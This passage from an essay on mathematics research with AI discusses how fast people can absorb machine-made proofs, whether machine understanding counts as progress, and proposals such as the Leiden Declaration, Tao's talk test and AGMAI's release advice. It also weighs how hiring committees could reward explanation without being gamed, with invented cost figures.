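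Suppose s, the share of learning time that AI can't shorten, is 0.4. If AI makes the rest ten times faster, people learn about 2.2 times as fast. Even if the rest took no time, they would learn only 2.5 times as fast. No one has measured s, and it probably varies with the proof and the reader.

Whether a speed-up of 2.5 is enough depends on how well the proofs are filtered. In the invented backlog example, people had to learn almost six times as fast to keep up without a filter, but only 11 per cent faster with a good one. AI that reliably picked out the proofs worth reading could therefore do more good than AI that explained every proof well. But such a filter has to judge which proofs contain new ideas, and Collas doubts that a trained system can do this in advance.

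Some of the time spent understanding a proof is also worth keeping. Avigad writes that it is hard to find the motivation to struggle with a question when ChatGPT can answer it in seconds, and the experiments on learning suggest that people who skip the struggle often learn less. An AI tutor that asks the reader to try a step before explaining it might take longer but teach more than one that explains it immediately.

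### Whether a machine's understanding would count

The discussion so far is based on the assumption that only people's understanding matters. If AI systems can explain why a result holds and use its ideas elsewhere, mathematics may advance whether or not people understand the result.

Anthropic's excerpts from the Fermat project contain behaviour that most people would call understanding in a student. One agent worked out why a theorem excluded the prime 2. The theorem's hypothesis gives enough information to draw the conclusion only for larger primes. Another agent doubted its claim that a statement was false in general and almost softened it, but then found a simple counterexample. Claude chose most of the excerpts, so they show the agents at their best, and Anthropic did not independently verify the mathematics in them. Even so, the agents did more than recite a known proof.

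People who would count this as progress can point to the uses of mathematics. A system that grasps a new theory could use it to design a better material or prove the next theorem, and patients or engineers would benefit without learning the theory. Avigad quotes the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who thought that asking if computers think was about as interesting as asking if submarines swim. On this view, mathematicians should ask what a system can do with an idea rather than whether it understands the idea.

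Thurston would say that AI can't do the explaining, because he asked how mathematicians advance human understanding. Collas also uses "understanding" only for people, though he considers machine understanding a real question and leaves it open. He sees a theorem as a way to pass on a capacity to think, which each reader has to rebuild. Avigad gives a political reason to care about the difference between human and machine understanding. Mathematics lets people ask precise questions and check the answers themselves, so they keep control of decisions they would otherwise hand to a system they can't question.

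A community's understanding also survives the loss of any one member, because others have learned it and can teach it. But Collas cites a life expectancy of about six months for a frontier model, and the company that owns a model can withdraw it. A successor might work out the same ideas again, but people could not count on that or on having access to it.

Both answers are reasonable because they concern different kinds of progress. A theory that only machines can follow could let people do more without adding to what they understand. It would also make understanding easier to gain, if the machine explains well and someone has the time and training to ask it good questions.

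## Changing what mathematicians are rewarded for

People are more likely to spend time explaining a proof if it helps them get a job. In *Dear conferences, journals, and hiring committees*, Harlev (2026), a PhD student at Cornell, describes using AI to solve an open problem in queueing theory, the study of waiting lines. Harlev then spent three weeks with an adviser refining the proof until its main idea was clear, and became anxious that somebody else would publish first. Under the present rules, those three weeks brought little reward and put Harlev's credit for the theorem at risk. Researchers who skip such work can publish more, so others competing for the same jobs have to skip it too.

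In 2026, mathematicians proposed several ways to change the rules for rewarding their work. Most of the proposals replace one proxy with another, so their value depends on how easily someone could satisfy the new rule without doing the work it is meant to reward.

### The Leiden Declaration

The proposal with the widest support is the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026). It grew out of a conference in Leiden in September 2025, and a working group of 16 published it on 2 June 2026. The International Mathematical Union endorsed it, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported more than 3,000 signatures by late August.

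Eleven of its 23 recommendations are for individual mathematicians. They include taking responsibility for correctness, naming only people as authors and weighing the ethical consequences of one's research. Eight are for professional societies and non-profit funders, and include writing publishing guidelines, insisting on peer review and supporting laboratories independent of industry. The remaining four are that policymakers should protect authors' rights, regulate AI companies, pay for public computing and consult experts instead of trusting press releases.

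Under the disclosure recommendation, authors should add a section to each paper listing the language models, proof assistants and other software they used, and referees who use AI should say how they used it. This would let people count AI solutions separately.

Authors should also make papers easier to review by giving precise references and, where feasible, a formal proof. That would shorten the queue of papers waiting to be checked. But an author could attach a huge Lean file whose statement differs subtly from the one in the paper, which would give the referee more to check.

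AI tools often fail to credit the work they draw on, so the Declaration says authors must look for the sources themselves and say so in the paper if they can't find a satisfactory attribution. People have more reason to share ideas if they still get credit when a model uses them. However, an author can easily add a standard sentence about untraceable sources without having looked for them.

The Declaration has no means of enforcement and doesn't recommend that departments change how they hire. It warns that AI may disrupt hiring and recognition, but it lists credit for discovery among the values to preserve. The blogger profbachman, in a post titled *The Leiden Declaration*, finds the recommendations "more concerned with preserving the culture of mathematics than its values". This criticism is fair about priority, which the Declaration does little to address, but unfair to the advice on reviewing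 and attribution, which would help under any system of rewards.

### Whether honesty pays

Some authors already follow the advice on disclosure. *From Authorial Mathematics to Studio Mathematics* (2026), for example, ends with a section that lists literature searches, language revision and code generation among the tasks its author gave to AI. Readers cannot check such a list, and an author may lose credit by being honest. Suppose referees give 20 per cent less credit to papers that disclose AI use, and journals catch one in 100 authors who hide it. An author who cares only about credit will then hide AI use unless getting caught would take away more credit than 20 papers bring.

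Tao calls covert AI use the scenario to avoid "at all costs". In *AI and Mathematical Research*, Alfes, Nikolaus and Thom (2026) warn that blanket bans may lead people to hide their AI use. Heavily penalizing disclosed use would probably have the same effect.

Hosseini et al. once supported compulsory disclosure of AI use, but *Disclosing generative AI use for writing assistance should be voluntary* (Hosseini et al., 2025) argues that authors can't say accurately which parts of a text came from AI, and that disclosure could increase bias against people whose first language is not English. This argument is about help with writing and is much weaker for proofs, because knowing who found the main idea, unlike knowing who corrected the grammar, tells readers a good deal about the mathematics. In July 2026 the International Science Council (2026) made a similar distinction in draft principles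 for a global standard, which would treat minor assistance differently from AI that replaces a researcher's decisions.

Even an author willing to divide the credit between human and AI may not be able to. A person may simplify a problem so that AI can prove a lemma, and the lemma may make the rest of the person's proof possible. *From Formulation to Articulation* (2026) recommends describing what the human and the AI each did instead of giving percentages for their shares of the paper.

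### Tao's talk test

Tao's own rule of thumb is stricter. He thinks a result should not appear in print unless its authors can convincingly show that they could give a clear, expert-level talk on it, with correct mathematics and proper credit. He would treat a proof that nobody can explain as incomplete, even if a proof assistant has accepted it.

This rule rewards authors for understanding their own work, which addresses opacity. It would also slow the race for priority, because nobody could publish a machine's proof before learning it. Tao does not name a journal that enforces the rule. The closest of the new projects he lists is *Mathematical Discourse*, a peer-reviewed video journal for research talks.

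A video is easier to fake than a live talk, since the speaker can read a script written by a model and nobody interrupts. Questions from experts are much harder to prepare for. Someone who bought a theorem from a paper mill could still pass a live test by studying the proof until they could answer the questions. They would get false credit for the discovery, but at least one person would understand the proof and could teach it. Few other measures make understanding the proof the best way to cheat. However, live tests take up experts' time and favour confident speakers working in their first language.

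The rule is too strict if it keeps a verified result off the record. The Riemann hypothesis, for example, is useful whether or not anyone can give a talk on Alpöge's proof. It would be better to record a verified statement at once and reserve journal publication, and most of the credit, for a proof somebody can explain. Palomar, a registry of formalized proofs that Tao also lists, is a natural place for the statement. But as *From Solvers to Research* notes, a checked proof does not show that a result is new or significant, or what people contributed to it. A committee that counted registry entries would soon have the same problem as one that counts theorems.

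The talk test also has to allow for long proofs by many people. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), the work of 32 mathematicians who met in October, suggests that large groups specify who did what, as laboratory scientists do. If the roles are not distinct, the authors should collectively understand the paper in detail.

### Advice to the companies

AI companies don't need academic jobs or journal publications, so a rule for authors has little effect on them. On 21 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that its internal model had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems, and that an independent group would advise on how to release the solutions.

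The group, AGMAI, has nine unpaid members, including Timothy Gowers and Martin Hairer. OpenAI had approached some of them about an external advisory board, but they formed an independent group instead. It offers advice to any AI company but has no power over what companies do.

AGMAI published *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) on 29 September, after more than 600 people replied to its request for mathematicians' views. It asks companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other researchers cannot use. For companies that do so anyway, its advice depends on whether anyone understands the proof. If a mathematician fully understands it, that person should post a preprint, submit it to a journal and give talks. If nobody does, the company should at least search the literature for related ideas, have a model rewrite the proof as an ordinary paper and formalize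 it as far as possible. The company should then place the paper in a scholarly repository that no AI company controls. AGMAI also asks for the prompts, the computing time and cost, and the number of comparable problems on which the model failed.

Companies now get publicity for releasing proofs that nobody understands, while volunteers do the work of understanding them. The recommendation most relevant to the backlog is that these companies should help pay for that work, with existing non-profit institutions deciding who receives the money.

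OpenAI released its 722 papers a week later and followed only part of this advice. It said how many problems the model had attempted, but withheld most of the prompts and used GitHub instead of a scholarly repository. In August, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *OpenAI announces the results of ten mathematical research problems*, the company had expressed "deep respect and understanding" for people worried about AI's effect on mathematics, including signatories of the Leiden Declaration.

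Hairer (2026) had foreseen the problem in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, where he wrote that companies could ignore the group or use its words for publicity, and that its nine members were not a representative sample of mathematicians. He joined because he thought people who refused to say how to do better could hardly complain about bad practice afterwards. Jerome Buzzi replied that if the companies had wanted to meet scholarly standards, they could easily have hired academics to help. The October release gives some support to Buzzi's doubt, and the Association for Human Mathematics later urged mathematicians, in its *Statements* (2026), to stop working with OpenAI. The advice still has one use when a company ignores it, because anyone can now compare a release with a published list.

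### Credit for explaining, refereeing and organising

David Bessis told The Philadelphia Inquirer that a casual announcement of a famous proof would obviously go viral, and asked what incentives people would have "to sort out the mess". Tao argues that mathematicians should give less credit for being first and more for exposition, refereeing, publication and canonicalization.

Harvard CMSA advises departments to stop treating the first proof as the main achievement, particularly when AI can produce it with little work. It recommends that hiring and promotion criteria explicitly recognise good questions, maintenance of shared projects, formalization work and readable versions of important AI proofs. Applicants could submit explanatory videos or statements about how they communicate. The report also suggests that papers cite whichever account of a result helps readers most, so that people who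 explain a theorem well would receive some of the citations that now go to whoever proved it.

Mathematicians have less incentive to work on a theorem once somebody else has published a proof, and these changes address that problem. In the earlier invented example of an opaque proof, the mathematician would not start explaining it until the credit for doing so was worth six months of effort instead of one.

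People who disagree about AI support this idea. Ng (2026), in *On proof and progress in mathematics in the age of generative LLMs*, opposes the use of language models on environmental and ethical grounds, but wants credit to depend on how much a person adds to human understanding. *Shaping the Future of Mathematics with AI* (Brune and van Erven, 2026), a draft plan for Dutch mathematics that welcomes AI's opportunities, also puts digesting and explaining results at the centre.

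Action has been slower. Harlev's examples of changed rules come from machine learning, where the journal TMLR now gives more weight to clear writing and limits how many papers an author may submit in a year. Several mathematics journals have so far only paused submissions while they consider what to do. Harlev wants hiring committees to rewrite their advertisements in the current round instead of waiting for the whole profession to agree. One department can't do much to change what candidates work on, because candidates apply to many places, but by moving early it can hire good explainers whom other departments undervalue.

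Each of these activities becomes easier to fake once somebody counts it. A referee can have a model write their reports. A contributor to a formal library can split one useful addition into ten small ones, and friends can agree to cite each other's expositions as the most helpful. Canonicalization is harder to fake because other people have to adopt the new version of a theorem. But adoption may take decades, and a young mathematician needs a job within a few years.

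Harvard CMSA also suggests that, for now, departments might accept research statements that leave out future plans. Applicants could then keep a promising direction to themselves until they had developed it. But the committee would lose some of its best evidence of whether a candidate can choose good problems, an ability the report recommends rewarding.

### Subtracting what AI can do

Guo (2026), in *Evaluating mathematical merit*, proposes giving a paper no credit for anything that standard AI tools can reproduce, even if a person did it by hand. The paper would be judged on what remains, which might be the choice of problem, a decisive observation, a new concept or the organisation of a theory. If mathematicians were judged this way, they could not build careers on theorems that a model can prove quickly.

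The proposal also removes the incentive to hide the use of AI, because Guo applies the same baseline to every paper. Journals therefore don't need unreliable AI detectors. Guo still wants authors to disclose what the tools did, and would give modest extra credit for a clear account of failed attempts.

Subtracting what AI can reproduce is difficult. Suppose a proof consists of a reduction, which turns the problem into a simpler one, and a lemma that settles the simpler problem. Given either part, a model can produce the other, but no model can produce both from scratch. If referees subtract each part because AI can reproduce it, nothing is left, even though AI could not have produced the whole proof.

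The baseline also changes as models improve. A student may start a thesis that no model could write and finish it after the next release, when most of it no longer earns credit. An author who wants credit can give a model poor instructions and report that it failed. If a referee tests a newer model after the paper is online, the model may succeed only because it found the paper.

Guo offers the rule as a set of personal principles. It conflicts with the Harvard CMSA summit's recommendation to give credit for independent proofs and partial progress even where they overlap with AI-generated work. The disagreement is smaller if each rule applies to a different decision. A journal can reasonably ask what a paper adds to what readers could get from a model. A department hiring someone needs to judge what that person can do, and a proof found without help is good evidence of that even if a model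 could have found it too.

The conflict over exposition is harder to resolve. Guo lists reorganising an argument and filling in omitted steps among AI's strengths. As models get better at these tasks, the rule would take away credit for exposition, whereas Tao and the Harvard summit call for giving it more credit.

### Papers that show where to go next

Lehalle (2026), in *When Proofs Are Abundant, What Is a Paper For?*, wants authors to say why they chose a problem and from what angle they approached it. For example, one proof of Pythagoras's theorem cuts up areas and another compares similar triangles, so a reader who knows the angle can see which other ideas might help. Authors should also divide the proof into steps and identify the weak ones, which prevent the result from being stronger, and the reusable ones, which would work in other settings.

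The fifth-power rule, that n and n⁵ always end in the same digit, is a small illustration. The reusable step in its proof is Fermat's theorem. The weak step is the last one, that a number divisible by 2 and 5 ends in 0, because it depends on writing numbers in base ten. A reader who notices this may see how to extend the rule to other bases. For example, n and n⁷ always end in the same digit in base 14.

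Lehalle points out that authors can hide a weak step by merging it with a stronger one. If only the second of three steps needs a restrictive assumption, a paper that combines the first two makes the assumption look necessary for both. His proposal therefore addresses opacity, and it could also ease congestion, since readers could go straight to the steps they might use. A program can check part of the statement by listing which assumptions a formal proof uses at each step.

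Lehalle himself describes how someone could defeat the scheme. Working out a proof's structure used to take so much effort that a good structure suggested the author had thought seriously about the problem. Now an author can state a theorem and ask a model for a structure. The result may be the weakest possible proof, made up entirely of weak steps, "and nobody will know it". He wants editors to demand a clear description of the steps and referees to test whether the weak ones are easy to improve, which again takes experts' time. Authors could also add trivial lemmas that look reusable, much as padding can inflate a measure of how far apart two proofs are.

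Some evidence suggests that AI texts lack what Lehalle wants. *AI and Human Approaches to Mathematical Problem Solving* (2026) found that the human texts in its sample emphasized methods, the limits of a result and follow-up questions more than the AI texts did. A compulsory statement might correct this, but an author can have a model write it and learn nothing. Lehalle's paper, from November, is still a work in progress, and he asks readers to improve its definitions.

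### A committee that counts expository articles

Suppose a hiring committee is persuaded to reward explanation, so it counts expository articles instead of theorems. This might work well in the first year, because candidates wrote most of their articles before the change and spent weeks on each one.

Candidates then respond to the committee's count of articles. Someone who explains mathematics well may write two good articles a year, while someone who has a model draft each article and spends a day tidying it produces 50. After five years the totals are 10 and 250. The slow writer has to copy the fast one or stop competing, as Harlev describes for theorems. Readers have far more articles and a harder time finding the good ones. If the committee counts only articles from refereed journals, candidates will send their generated articles to those journals.

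The committee could ask for just two articles from each candidate and read them. The number of articles would then stop mattering, but a candidate could submit the best two of 50 AI drafts. That is a problem if the committee wants to know whether the candidate could teach a course or work through the next opaque proof, because the articles would be little evidence of either. It matters less if the committee wants to reward clear articles, which help readers no matter who wrote them.

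An oral examination tests that directly. Etingof and Gerovitch want hiring to rely more on talks, discussion and oral examination, and less on papers alone. The difficulty is that this takes time. The figures below are invented and assume 300 applicants, five minutes to count a candidate's articles, two hours to read an article, and three examiners who each spend five hours on a candidate, including preparation.

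| What the committee does | Hours of work | What a candidate with little understanding needs |
|---|---|---|
| Counts expository articles | 25 | Many articles from a model |
| Reads two articles by each applicant | 1,200 | Two good articles from a model |
| Examines every applicant | 4,500 | Enough study to answer experts' questions |
| Counts articles, then examines the top ten | 175 | Many articles from a model, then enough study to answer experts' questions |

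Examining everyone would take one person about two and a half years of full-time work. The combination in the last row would take much less time, but it still uses the count to decide who gets examined. Suppose that 30 of the 300 applicants are excellent and that AI has made the count no better than a lottery. A shortlist of ten would then include one excellent applicant on average. About a third of the time it would include none, so even a perfect examination couldn't find one. The count could also be worse than a lottery if the best explainers refuse to mass-produce articles.

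Reading one article by each applicant before choosing the ten would bring the total to 750 hours. That is a more sensible compromise, although a model could have written the article.

### What the defences cost

A committee can make the measures that take less work more reliable by questioning candidates about work they did not expect to discuss. If a candidate lists ten articles but understands only five, a question about one article chosen at random exposes the gap half the time, and questions about three expose it 11 times in 12. Candidates who know this will list only what they can explain, which is what the committee wants. The committee has to ask the questions in person or under supervision, because a candidate on a video call can have a model suggest answers. Traveling to the interview costs money and is harder for people with children or visa problems.

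Occasional checks across all applicants could miss people who then end up at the top of the list, like the careless labs in Smaldino and McElreath's simulation. Questioning everyone on the shortlist avoids this, since nobody can get the job without being examined.

Using several measures also helps, as long as no single one can outweigh the rest. If a committee adds up theorems, articles and referee reports, the candidate who most inflates the easiest measure will win. If the committee caps how much each measure can count, a corrupted measure stops distinguishing between candidates but does no further damage. Having several measures is hardest on young mathematicians, who may feel that they now need theorems, articles, videos and Lean code. Someone brilliant at only one of these could lose to someone adequate at all of them.

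Expert judgement is the hardest of these to game because it has no formula to optimize, but it is also the most open to bias. A committee that stops relying on theorems loses the protection against favouritism that Bessis saw in them. It could reduce this risk by asking every candidate the same opening questions, adding an examiner from another university, and recording the reasons for each decision, though this would take more work.

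Keeping criteria secret, as Clarivate does with its thresholds, takes less work. But Harlev wants committees to state clearly what they value, and secret criteria would favour candidates whose supervisors know the committee. A department can announce that it rewards explanation and will question every finalist, without revealing which article the questions will cover.

Harvard CMSA accepts that its changes may put a greater burden on faculty and hopes the burden will be temporary. The burden may last, because the people who can examine a candidate are often the same people who can referee and explain proofs. In the invented example, examining ten finalists takes 150 hours. If an expert can check and explain one AI result in a 40-hour week, the time spent on each appointment would be enough to check and explain almost four.
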